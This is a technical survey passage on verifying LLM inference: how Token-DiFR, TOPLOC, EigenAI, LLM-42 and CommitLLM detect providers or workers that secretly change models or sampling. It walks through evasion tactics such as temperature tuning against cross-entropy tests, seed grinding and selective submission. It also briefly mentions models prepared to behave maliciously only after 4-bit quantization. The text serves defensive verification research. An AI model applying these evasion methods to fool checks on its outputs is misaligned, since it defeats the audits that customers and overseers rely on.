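The shape alone may be a poor guide, because Templar Research found that large models often produce two clusters of probabilities, one near zero. It rejected a measure of how two-peaked the distribution is as too unreliable. The most useful statistic was the 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the probabilities fall below. In the example, the tenth-lowest probability is 0.09 for the honest worker and 0.01 for the dishonest one. Templar Research applies the test to the whole response and again to its opening, where edits are most likely. The test still produces occasional false alarms,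 so a worker is penalised only when a significant share of the sampled responses fail. In contrast, a worker that fails the fingerprint check is banned immediately for about two hours.

### How responses end and who picks the prompts

Long responses take more compute to generate, so workers have a reason to cut them short. INTELLECT-2's validators accepted a response only if it reached the maximum length or ended with the model's end-of-response token. If it ended with that token, the required model also had to give the token a probability above 0.1.

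This rule stops a worker from ending a response in the middle of a calculation, where the end token is very unlikely. A worker can still cut a response short where stopping is plausible but not certain. Suppose a response passes five points at which the end token has a probability of 0.12. An honest sampler continues past all five 53% of the time, while a dishonest worker can stop at the first one every time and pass the check. The rule also rejects some honest work. If the end token has a probability of 0.05, an honest sampler will pick it one time in twenty, and the validator will then reject the response.

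Workers could not choose their own problems either. A seed determined which problems a worker received:

$$\text{seed} = \text{worker's address} \times \text{round} + \text{submissions so far in this round}$$

For a worker with address 1234 who has already made two submissions in round 50, the seed is 61,702. The validator computes the same seed, repeats the selection and checks that the responses answer the right problems. This prevents a worker from picking easy problems or resubmitting finished ones. Everything in the formula is predictable, though, so a worker could in principle sit out rounds with hard problems or try many addresses before joining, which is a form of seed grinding.

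The formula determines only the problems, not the random numbers used to sample tokens. Validators also checked that the reported scores were within a permitted range, but this cannot catch a worker who reports a score of 1 for a wrong answer. Templar Research's validators instead recompute the score.

### Cheating that still looks like likely text

All these checks look for text to which the required model assigns low probability, so they are weak against changes that keep the text likely. The simplest such change is a lower temperature. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities in the example become about 99%, 1% and 0.01%. Token C is almost never sampled, so a test that looks only for too many unlikely tokens would miss the change. The model would then learn from less varied responses than its developers intended.

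Raising the temperature slightly, to 1.1, increases the share of C from 1% to about 1.5%. A validator that only counts Cs needs roughly 4,600 such positions to detect this change 90% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. INTELLECT-2's main run asked for responses of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, so validators could gather enough data by pooling a worker's responses.

Cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of all the tokens, uses more of the evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that it could distinguish temperature 1.1 from 1.0. But when they tested it against a worker who generates text with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B and tunes the temperature until the cross-entropy matches that of the correct model, detection fell to near chance. A validator that examined the full distribution of probabilities might do better, but a worker could respond by tuning more than one setting.

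This kind of test can miss a logit bias completely. If a worker biases the choice between two equally likely shoe brands, the validator still records a probability of 0.5 whichever brand appears. To find the bias, the validator would have to know which words to count and check how often each brand appears.

A worker can also pass every check by generating responses honestly but submitting only some of them, which can save money. Suppose half of all responses to a problem take 2,000 tokens and half take 10,000, so an honest worker generates 6,000 tokens per response on average. A dishonest worker abandons any response that has not finished after 2,000 tokens and starts again. This takes two attempts on average, or 4,000 tokens per accepted response, which saves one third. Every submitted token comes from the required model with the right settings, and every response ends normally. But the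 model is then trained on a skewed sample, in which problems that need long reasoning appear to have short solutions. A validator could notice this only by comparing response lengths across workers.

### TOPLOC v2

Prime Intellect acknowledged in *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in sampling or arbitrary text fed through the forward pass. The company introduced TOPLOC v2 for its next project, which used outside workers to generate a dataset. Workers draw tokens by Gumbel-max sampling with random numbers that the validator can reproduce. The validator can then estimate which token the worker should have drawn at each position, checking all positions in parallel and making some allowance for rounding. This check can in principle catch a worker that favors one of two equally likely brands, because the random numbers determine which brand it should have written.

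More than 1,250 graphics processors joined the project over three days and produced four million responses. Prime Intellect reported in *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) that checking a response typically cost 25 times less than generating it again, and that the false-positive rate was 0.000925%, or 37 penalties. That percentage is 37 divided by four million, so it counts every penalty as a false positive. Penalties were rare, but a check that missed most cheating could have produced the same rate.

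## Token-DiFR: replaying a response with a shared seed

TOPLOC v2 works because a validator can reproduce the random numbers that a worker should have used. Karvonen and colleagues built a general test on the same idea, called Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), and measured how small a change it can detect. They released it in November 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed. The verifier uses it to work out which token an honest sampler would have picked at each position, and measures how far the provider's tokens depart from those.

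The provider sends only the text, and vLLM already accepts a seed with each request, so the serving software needs no changes. The verifier must have the model's weights, which limits the method to open-weight models and to companies checking their own servers. A company that logs its seeds can also check any old response.

### Scoring one token

The verifier starts with the prompt, the finished response, the decoding settings and the seed.

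1. It runs the whole text through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position.
2. It applies the agreed temperature and filters.
3. It recomputes the Gumbel noise for each position from the seed. In the scheme that Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe, the sampler hashes the seed together with the token's position, so every position has its own noise.
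4. It adds the noise to the logits and finds the token with the largest sum.

The score at position $t$ is the difference between that largest sum and the sum for the provider's token $y$:

$$s_t = \max_i\,(\hat z_i + T g_i) - (\hat z_y + T g_y)$$

Here $\hat z_i$ is the verifier's logit for token $i$, $T$ is the agreed temperature, and $g_i$ is the noise. The maximum covers only the tokens that pass the filters. The score is 0 if the provider's token is the one the verifier would have picked.

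In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, noise values of −0.3, 1.1 and 0.4 gave sums of 1.7, 2.1 and 0.4 at temperature 1. The verifier therefore expects B.

| Token in the provider's text | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2.1 | 0 |
| A | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.7 |

A provider that secretly used temperature 0.5 would have picked A here, and one that added a bias of 2 to C would have picked C. Rounding can also cause a mismatch, but usually with a much smaller score. If the noise for A were 0.099, A's sum would be 2.099, just below B's. An honest provider whose logit for A came out 0.002 higher would pick A, and the score would be 0.001.

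If the provider's token is one that top-k or top-p should have removed, the score is infinite. The verifier therefore caps each score at some level $c$ before averaging over $n$ tokens:

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\min(s_t, c)$$

Karvonen and colleagues set the cap at a high percentile of the scores from honest runs. The 99.9th percentile worked well for detecting coarsely rounded weights, while the 99.999th was better for rare bugs, because most of the evidence for those comes from a few large scores. In some of their experiments, a good choice of cap cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

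### Why the seed helps

Suppose the provider in the three-token example uses temperature 1.1 instead of 1. An auditor who knows the logits but not the seed can only count tokens, and needs about 2,500 draws to detect the change 90% of the time. With the seed, the auditor can recompute each draw. The two temperatures select different tokens in 2.8% of draws, so 80 draws contain at least one mismatch 90% of the time. If the auditor's logits were exact, one mismatch would be enough to detect the change. The seed helps more when the change is smaller, because the share of mismatches falls in proportion to the change, while the evidence from counting falls with the square of the change.

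Rounding reduces this advantage. A temperature of 1.1 can only swap tokens whose sums were already close, so the resulting scores are small, never exceeding 9% of the difference between the two tokens' logits, or 0.09 for A and B. Rounding can also produce scores of this size in an honest response when two tokens' sums nearly tie.

The same reasoning applies to a logit bias, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test. If a provider adds 2 to the logit of one of two equally likely shoe brands, the choice changes 38% of the time, and the chance that ten replayed choices all match is below 1%. A typical mismatch scores about 0.8, while only one or two honestly generated tokens in 1,000 scored above 0.15 on Llama-3.1-8B. A bias of 0.1 would be much harder to find, since it changes 2.5% of the choices and produces scores of at most 0.1. A verifier has to replay responses in which the model names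 a shoe brand. It should also look at individual large scores, because one changed word barely moves the average of a long answer.

### The version for inverse-CDF sampling

For engines that use the inverse-CDF draw, such as Hugging Face's library and Ollama, the verifier checks whether the random number $u$ falls inside the stretch that belongs to the provider's token, with some allowance for rounding. If the stretch runs from $a$ to $b$, the score is

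$$\log\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-u}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-u}{\sigma}\right) + \epsilon\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ sets how much rounding error to allow for, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The formula treats the provider's effective $u$ as the shared $u$ plus normally distributed noise, and calculates how likely the noisy value is to land on the provider's token. Unlike the Gumbel score, this score is highest for a good match.

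At temperature 1, the boundary between A and B lies at 0.6652. If $u$ = 0.6650 and $\sigma$ = 0.001, the verifier would pick A. If the provider returned B, the expression in brackets is about 0.4 and its logarithm is about −0.9, a mild penalty. If the provider returned C, whose stretch begins at 0.910, the expression is almost exactly $\epsilon$ and the score is extremely low.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a slower method for samplers that have no convenient formula. The verifier adds small random errors to its own logits, then runs the provider's sampling code on the result with the shared seed. It repeats this, say, 1,000 times and counts how often the provider's token comes out. They found this method often performs nearly as well as the formulas.

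### How many tokens it takes to detect a change

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per response, and the published score tables contain between 380,000 and 810,000 tokens for each configuration. The reference setup was vLLM on an Nvidia H200 processor with 16-bit weights, temperature 1, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50.

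To see how much honest setups differ, the researchers repeated the runs on older A100 processors, split the model across four processors, and replaced vLLM with Hugging Face's software while copying vLLM's sampling procedure. They then changed one thing at a time to imitate a faulty or dishonest provider. Two changes affected the forward pass, one by using 4-bit weights and the other by storing the key-value cache (saved intermediate results for earlier tokens) in 8 bits. The rest affected the sampling step: a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1, and a bug that ignored the logits 1% of the time and picked uniformly at random from the top 2 or top 32 tokens.

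Most tokens match even when something is wrong. For the two smaller models, honest setups agreed with the verifier on about 99% of tokens. Llama still agreed on 92% with 4-bit weights and on 76% with the wrong seed, because one token often has nearly all the probability and is chosen almost regardless of the random numbers. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence, and the verifier has to average over many tokens.

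For the 30-billion-parameter model, the table gives the smallest tested batch size at which Token-DiFR separated honest from altered output almost perfectly, with at most 1% false alarms. The honest runs for that model used a mix of processors, but all used vLLM.

| Change | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | 100 |
| 4-bit weights | 100 to 500 | 1,000 |
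| 8-bit key-value cache | 1,000 to 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | at most a few thousand | not detected with 10,000 |
| Random choice from the top 2, 1% of the time | at most a few thousand | not detected from the average score |

The paper's main result is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That figure covers all possible alarm thresholds. When false alarms are limited to 1%, the corresponding figure for the 30-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens is 0.977, which is still good but would miss some cases. A provider's customers would probably care more about the second figure.

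The score tables also include a top-p of 0.85 instead of 0.95. On Llama, this change raised the average score to 0.03, while honest setups stayed below 0.005. Using 4-bit weights gave an average of 0.04, so the lower top-p is about as easy to detect.

### Where honest hardware hides a change

Qwen3-30B-A3B was harder to check because its honest runs varied more. When the provider and verifier both used vLLM on an H200, 99.9% of tokens matched. The match rate was about 97% with an A100 and 95% with Hugging Face's software, so the claim that over 98% of tokens match does not hold for every honest setup. The model sends each token through only part of its network, and a small rounding difference might change which part. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether this or the software caused the variation.

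A run at temperature 1.1 matched the verifier on 99% of tokens and had an average score below 0.005, while an honest run on a single A100 averaged 0.02. So no threshold on the average score can accept the honest run and reject the altered one. When the verifier used the same processor and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both the temperature change and the top-2 bug.

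A verifier that copies the provider's hardware and code may also copy the provider's bugs. The top-k fault in Anthropic's TPU servers would have been easy to miss with a reference that ran the same faulty operation, whereas an independent implementation would have given high scores wherever the fault had dropped the most likely token.

Looking only at the largest scores can also recover the lost sensitivity. For the top-2 bug, the researchers set every score below the 99.99th percentile of honest scores to zero, capped the rest, and averaged the results. With 10,000 tokens, this perfectly separated output with the bug from honest output.

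They do not show results of this method for temperature, but their data suggest it would work there too. At a temperature of 1.1, top-p keeps some tokens that it would have removed at temperature 1, and each of these gets an infinite score before capping. Tokens with infinite scores made up 40 of every 10,000 in the altered run, compared with at most 12 in the honest vLLM runs. This difference is large enough to detect in a batch of 10,000 tokens, but it would not exist if the provider sampled from the whole vocabulary, because it depends on the top-p filter.

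The verifier also has to decide which differences to accept from an honest provider. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the main results for this model because they diverged about as much as runs with an 8-bit cache. Including the Hugging Face runs makes the 8-bit cache hard to detect. Excluding them seems reasonable for a customer who was promised vLLM, but a provider using different software could fairly object.

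### Tuning the temperature to fool a cross-entropy test

Cross-entropy (the average negative log probability of the tokens) is the obvious alternative because it needs no shared seed. It was 0.50 to 0.51 for honest Llama output in these experiments. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 0.56, because the rounded model more often picks tokens to which the correct model assigns low probability.

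A dishonest provider can hide this by lowering the temperature, which favours likely tokens and brings the average back down. This worked with both an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights. For 4-bit Llama, Karvonen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.89, and the published average for that run is 0.46, below the honest level. Their classifiers treated only higher values as suspicious, but a test that also flagged unusually low values could have detected it. The provider could then avoid detection by choosing a temperature between 0.89 and 1.

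The trick works because many different texts have the same average. With a shared seed, the verifier compares individual tokens, and lowering the temperature does little to make the 4-bit model's tokens match. When the provider lowered the temperature, adding a second deviation to the 4-bit quantization, the share of matching tokens rose only from 92% to 93%, and the average Token-DiFR score rose from 0.04 to 0.05.

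To pass, a provider would have to run the correct model to find out which tokens it picks with the agreed seed. The provider could draft the text with a small model, but it would have to correct every token that fails the replay, so the customer would receive exactly what honest sampling produces. The uncorrected draft would pass a check that uses a fingerprint of the forward pass.

Cross-entropy detected the temperature of 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the average Token-DiFR score missed, because a higher temperature directly increases the share of unlikely tokens. But it typically needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as 4-bit weights, and its normal value depends on the text. For example, a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones. A verifier can compute both scores from the same forward pass with almost no extra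 computation.

### Activation-DiFR

The same researchers designed a second test, Activation-DiFR, for the forward pass alone. It is a fingerprint like TOPLOC. At a given token, the provider takes the vector of activations $a$, which has 4,096 or more entries, and multiplies it by a random matrix $P$ to get a much shorter vector of, for example, 8 numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations $\hat a$ and measures the distance

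$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a\rVert_2$$

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so when two forward passes differ noticeably, their fingerprints usually do too. The activations differ slightly even at positions where both models pick the same token, so each position provides some evidence. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999, compared with 300 tokens for Token-DiFR.

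Activation-DiFR's fingerprints were also 25% to 75% smaller than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with TOPLOC's 32, to detect an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999 when the provider used an A100 and the verifier used an H200.

Activation-DiFR cannot detect changes to the sampling step. With false alarms limited to 1%, its AUC was 0.51 for both a wrong seed and a temperature of 1.1, even with 16 tokens. The unrestricted AUC of about 0.87 in both cases is probably an artefact, because the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware and the altered ones from a single kind, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using Activation-DiFR together with Token-DiFR where the stakes justify it.

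### Spot checks at temperature zero

Most providers don't let customers control or reproduce the random draw, but a customer can avoid the problem by requesting temperature 0. The noise term then disappears, and the score becomes the gap between the highest logit and the logit of the provider's token. Anyone with the weights can run this test today without the provider's help.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services for Llama 3.1 8B this way, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting the conversation, with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but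 it does not by itself show that a service is worse.

These checks can find a wrong model, an altered prompt, or a logit bias large enough to change the top token, but they cannot test the temperature, filters or random draws used for other customers. A dishonest provider could also run the correct model for requests at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for the rest. Checking ordinary traffic requires a shared seed.

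The software package *token-difr* implements the method. An early version runs on the verifier's own hardware and checks text sampled at temperature 1, provided the user supplies the exact temperature, top-k, top-p and seed. A later version can audit services through the OpenRouter gateway for less than 2 cents each, but only at temperature 0, because providers have no common standard for seeds. It sends 100 prompts, collects up to 200 tokens for each, and compares them with the probabilities reported by another company, Fireworks. The user no longer needs a graphics processor but has to trust Fireworks, or first test it against a local copy of the model or the model developer's own service.

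Match rates from these audits are generally above 95%. The package's documentation lists several innocent reasons for a lower rate:

| Cause | Typical drop in match rate |
|---|---|
| Different system prompt | 5% to 20% |
| Different format for the conversation | 1% to 5% |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 1% to 3% |
| Converting text back into tokens | 1% to 3% |
| A different model | 20% or more |

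The third and fourth rows overlap completely, so a small drop in the match rate could come from weights that are cheaper to run or occur without any change in the weights. Some providers return the tokens themselves, which removes the last conversion and often raises the match rate above 98%.

### What the verifier has to know about the sampler

The seed is useful only if the verifier can generate the same random numbers from it as the provider did and use them in the same way. This is easy with vLLM, whose sampling code is public. A provider with private code would have to share it or offer a standard sampling mode. Karvonen and colleagues urge providers to adopt a common procedure, arguing that sampling takes so little time that a standard version wouldn't slow them down.

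The paper does not test constrained decoding. In principle, a verifier could apply the same mask before looking for the largest sum, but it would need the exact constraint and the details of how the engine applied it. The same applies to penalties and logit biases that the customer requested.

The paper also did not test speculative decoding, in which a large model accepts or rejects tokens drafted by a small one. After a rejection, the sampler draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. If the large model accepts the whole draft, the sampler draws one extra token. The paper proposes that the server record whether each token was an accepted draft token, a replacement, or an extra token. The verifier would then run both models over the finished text and replay the relevant draw. Because the provider supplies this record, it could label a token in whichever way made it pass, so the verifier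 should also recompute the draws that decided between acceptance and rejection.

Newer designs may make such replays easier. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) computes random draws from the request's seed and the token's absolute position, so different processors can reproduce them without exchanging data. The design is meant for speed, but a verifier could rebuild the draws the same way.

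Even with full information, a check on several thousand tokens usually covers many responses and gives little evidence about any one of them. If a provider used 4-bit weights for one request in 100, the average score across a mixed batch would rise by only a hundredth as much as if it used them for every request. Scoring each long response separately helps detect large changes like this one, but would probably miss a small temperature change in a few responses.

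Agreeing on a seed also doesn't settle who chooses it. If the provider chooses it, a response found by seed grinding will pass the replay at every token.

### Later work on the tolerance for rounding

A provider can still choose between two nearly tied tokens without being noticed, because a verifier that accepts small scores has to accept them whatever their cause. Rinberg and colleagues use the same kind of scores to put an upper limit on how much hidden information a compromised server could send out in ordinary responses.

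The choice of reference can matter more than the size of the tolerance. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* applies Token-DiFR to models that an attacker has prepared to behave normally at full precision but maliciously after their weights are rounded to 4 bits. Honest 4-bit models also failed the test when compared with a full-precision reference. These failures reflected a real difference between 4-bit and 16-bit models, but they didn't help find the attack. When the researchers instead compared each model with an honest baseline at the same precision, the test flagged every malicious model they tried and no honest ones.

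*IMMACULATE* (2026) checks sampling separately from numerical differences. The provider commits to the logits it used. For an audited request, it then proves that its tokens follow from those logits and reports how far the logits are from those of the full-precision model. The sampling check therefore needs no allowance for rounding. A provider could still alter the committed logits within the distance the auditor accepts.

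Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the verifier can remove the tolerance. Statistical tests like Token-DiFR limit how much a provider can hide but cannot reduce it to zero. In Cankaya's experiments, unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software gave bit-identical results when the processor type, software versions, weight format, batch size and division of the model across processors were the same, whatever the other requests in the batch contained. The exceptions were a few routines for integer weights that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

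Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service runs. Only the batch size changes constantly, and in the simplest case, recording it takes one extra number per forward pass. The verifier does not need the same processors, because Cankaya wrote a CPU program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. On parts of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced every intermediate value exactly, including all 71 million in a test of the attention layer with 4,000 tokens.

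Imitating the hardware is slow, but a verifier can check a random sample. If a provider misreports a share $p$ of its responses and the verifier checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Checking 3,200 responses would give a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one in 1,000. Cankaya estimates that checking this many responses a day would take roughly 30 server CPUs for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, assuming the imitation is ten times slower than ordinary computation.

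With exact logits, the verifier could require every token to match. It would still need a reliable record of the temperature, filters and seed, which Cankaya's list of things to record leaves out.

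## EigenAI and CommitLLM: receipts that record the seed and decoding settings

A verifier needs the seed and decoding settings to replay a response. The provider must commit to both before any dispute, because otherwise it could wait for a challenge and then search for a seed that reproduces the response. If a one-word answer has a probability of 1%, the provider will usually find a seed that produces it within about 100 tries.

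In two designs from 2026, the provider issues a receipt with each response, a short record that the provider cannot change later without being noticed. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) makes the whole computation repeat bit for bit, so a verifier can rerun a request and compare the results. CommitLLM keeps the provider's normal serving process and lets a customer check selected tokens afterwards.

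### How EigenAI makes a rerun exact

EigenAI treats a response as the output of a function with five inputs: the model, the type of processor, the prompt, the seed and the decoding policy (settings such as top-k and top-p). If the function always returns the same bytes for the same inputs, any difference in a rerun means someone changed an input or the hardware failed.

Rounding depends on the order of additions, so EigenAI fixes that order. Its engine builds on llama.cpp and adds custom routines for multiplying matrices. Each block of threads on the graphics processor computes a separate part of the result without exchanging data with other blocks. Within a block, the threads add their partial sums in pairs, always in the same pattern. The routines never use atomic additions, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Some operations still use Nvidia's closed-source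 cuBLAS library, whose deterministic settings the operator has to turn on.

Everyone who runs or checks a request must also use the same processor model and driver version, and the request identifies the software package by its hash. That hash also fixes the sampler's code, including the order in which it applies temperature and filters, which a list of settings alone doesn't specify. The sampler uses a seeded generator and goes through the tokens in a fixed order. In an inverse-CDF draw, changing the order would assign the same random number to a different token. During testing, faulty memory caused some mismatches, so operators must also use error-correcting memory.

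In the main test, two machines with Nvidia H100 processors ran 1,000 prompts covering summaries, reasoning and code. Each run produced a single hash of the prompt, logits and tokens. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. They also matched when Alves and colleagues varied the batch size by 20% in either direction and ran other jobs on the same processors. The range of batch sizes was narrow, since the batch on a live server can grow from one request to hundreds.

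An older A100 processor never produced the same hash as an H100, although the logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷. The text would probably still have matched nearly every time. In the three-token example at temperature 1, a shift of 10⁻⁷ in A's logit changes about one draw in 45 million. But EigenAI confiscates money when a rerun gives a different result, so it cannot accept even rare mismatches between honest runs and therefore needs a separate group of verifiers for each type of processor.

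### Receipts and disputes in EigenAI

A request goes through these steps:

1. The customer writes a request that contains the software hash, processor type, driver version, decoding policy, seed and prompt, and signs it.
2. The operator, as EigenAI calls the provider, runs the model. It encrypts the request and response and posts them to EigenDA, a public storage network.
3. The operator signs and posts a receipt. This contains a hash of the request, a hash of the response, the model's identifier, the processor type and a pointer to the encrypted data.
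4. A challenge period begins. If nobody objects before it ends, the result stands.

The receipt includes a hash of the request, which covers the seed and decoding settings, so changing either would change the hash. The customer also gets the seed in readable form with the response.

Anyone can ask for a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun the request. A light audit carries no penalty. In a full challenge, the system draws a committee from verifiers who have put up collateral through EigenLayer, a protocol built on the Ethereum blockchain. Each member reruns the request and votes on whether the output matches the original byte for byte. If at least two thirds vote yes, the original result stands. Otherwise, the operator loses collateral and the majority's output replaces the disputed one.

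Cheating loses money on average when

$$(1-\pi)\,G - \pi S < 0$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance of a challenge, $G$ the gain from cheating and $S$ the collateral lost. The condition holds when $\pi$ is above $G/(G+S)$. A one-in-1,000 chance of a challenge deters an operator who could gain $10 and lose $10,000. Alves and colleagues write that cheating is unprofitable for any reasonable challenge probability, but this depends on the gain being small relative to the collateral. One of the main uses they give is deciding the outcome of prediction markets. If a false ruling is worth as much as the collateral, the chance of a challenge has to exceed one half.

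EigenAI also states that a single honest rerun is enough to detect fraud. That is true for whoever does the rerun, but the penalty depends on the committee. EigenAI assumes that verifiers holding at least two thirds of the collateral are honest. If the share is exactly two thirds, a random committee of nine would have fewer than six honest members about 35% of the time, and the dishonest members could then have an honest operator punished.

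Small changes to the sampler are much easier to catch with exact replay than with statistical replay, because one mismatched token is enough to reveal them. Suppose an operator secretly adds 0.1 to the logit of one of two equally likely shoe brands. This changes 2.5% of the choices, so replaying 91 choices gives a 90% chance of finding at least one mismatch. A customer who could only count brands would need about 3,400 answers to detect the change.

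### What exact repetition costs

Alves and colleagues report that their fixed-order routines increased the time for a complete response by 1.8%, measured with a batch of 8 and sequences of 1,024 tokens. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger slowdown in SGLang, another widely used serving engine, whose deterministic mode is based on the batch-invariant routines from Thinking Machines. With Llama-3.1-8B on H100 processors, that mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload.

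Much of the loss comes from matrix multiplication. When a batch is small, there may be too few separate results to keep the whole processor busy, so fast routines split each long sum into parts, compute the parts at the same time and add them together. The number of parts depends on the batch size, so the rounding does too. A batch-invariant routine cannot adjust the split to suit the batch. The one Gond and colleagues tested peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS. It lacked support for some newer hardware features, so better engineering could recover part of the difference.

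LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang replaced its routines for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. The deterministic mode applies to the whole batch, so if one request requires a repeatable answer, all of them have to use the slower routines. In one test, a server generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, and 415 when one of the 11 required a repeatable answer.

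LLM-42 avoids this by generating text with the ordinary fast routines and then correcting the few tokens that rounding has changed. Suppose it checks four positions at a time:

1. The first token comes from a pass over the prompt that always runs in the same way. The server generates the next three tokens in whatever batch is available.
2. The server feeds all four tokens through the same model in one pass of fixed size. Most routines add in the same order whenever the size of the input is the same, so this pass gives repeatable results. It produces its own version of the three tokens and one more.
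3. If the three tokens match, the server keeps them and the extra one.
4. If only the first of the three matches, the server keeps it, takes the second from the checking pass and generates the rest again.

The server also replaces its saved intermediate results with those from the checking pass, so earlier rounding differences cannot affect later tokens. It checks eight requests together, with 64 tokens from each. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, the server had to regenerate less than 3% of tokens on seven of eight workloads and 11% on the other.

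| Method | Reported cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EigenAI | 1.8% more time | Batch of 8 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24% to 36% less throughput | All requests |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 55% less throughput | One of 11 requests needs it |
| LLM-42 | 2% less throughput | One of 11 requests needs it |

EigenAI's figure is weak evidence about the overhead on a busy server, because the test was small and used a different engine. When every request was deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower on the eighth.

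PyTorch's usual function for random draws does not give repeatable results when requests share a batch, even with a fixed seed. SGLang replaced it with Gumbel-max sampling that computes its noise by hashing the seed, and LLM-42 uses the same sampler.

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 for testing and debugging, and the check in step 2 runs on the provider's own server. An outside verifier with the same hardware could presumably repeat only the checking passes, which would be much faster than generating the text one token at a time. However, customers request a repeatable answer by setting a flag, which is a drawback for audits because a dishonest provider would know which requests someone might check. Cankaya's approach of recording the batch size avoids both the slower routines and the flag, but the verifier must reproduce whatever order of addition the server used.

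### How CommitLLM audits an ordinary server

Federico Carrone, Diego Kingston, Manuel Puebla and Mauro Toscano designed CommitLLM. CCSD (2026), a cryptography centre at the University of Buenos Aires, announced it in April with the software company LambdaClass. CommitLLM works only for open-weight models. The provider generates text on its usual hardware and sends a receipt that commits the provider to the prompt, the trace of the computation, the configuration, the sampling randomness and the number of tokens. The provider keeps the underlying data for a limited time in case of an audit.

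The customer can then name some token positions and layers, and the provider must reveal the data for them. Because the receipt already fixes that data, the provider cannot replace it with a clean version after learning which positions the customer picked. LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* documentation divides the checks roughly as follows.

| Part of the computation | How the verifier checks it | Strength |
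|---|---|---|
| Large matrix products | Freivalds' method | Exact, apart from a tiny chance of error |
| Conversion between number formats | Recomputation | Exact |
| Attention | Recomputation within a tolerance | Approximate |
| Saved results for earlier tokens | Random sample, or all of them in a deep audit | Statistical, unless the audit is deep |
| Decoding policy | Replay from the final scores | Exact for supported settings |

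Matrix products make up most of the work in a forward pass. Freivalds' method, from 1977, checks one without repeating it. Suppose the provider says that multiplying a weight matrix $W$ by a vector $x$ gave the result $y$, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix} 17 \\ 43 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the audit, the verifier picks a secret random vector, say $r = (6, 10)$, and computes $rW = (42, 46)$. It can reuse this for every product that involves $W$. To check $y$, it compares two numbers:

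$$(rW)x = 42 \times 5 + 46 \times 7 = 532, \qquad ry = 6 \times 17 + 10 \times 43 = 532$$

The two numbers agree. If the provider had reported (17, 44), the second number would have been 542. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the check takes about 16,000 multiplications, compared with 67 million for the full product.

The vector $r$ has to stay secret. A provider that knew it could report (22, 40), which is wrong but also gives 532. If the verifier does its arithmetic modulo a prime $p$ and picks $r$ at random, a provider that doesn't know $r$ has only a $1/p$ chance of getting a given wrong answer accepted. The verifier also needs the weights to compute $rW$. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which presents a different system of sampled proofs, notes that an auditor who has only a commitment to secret weights cannot run this check.

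Freivalds' method tests for exact equality, so ordinary rounding differences would make it fail. CommitLLM's published measurements are for models that use 8-bit whole numbers for both weights and activations, which avoids the problem because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order. A customer who was promised a 16-bit model would need a different check.

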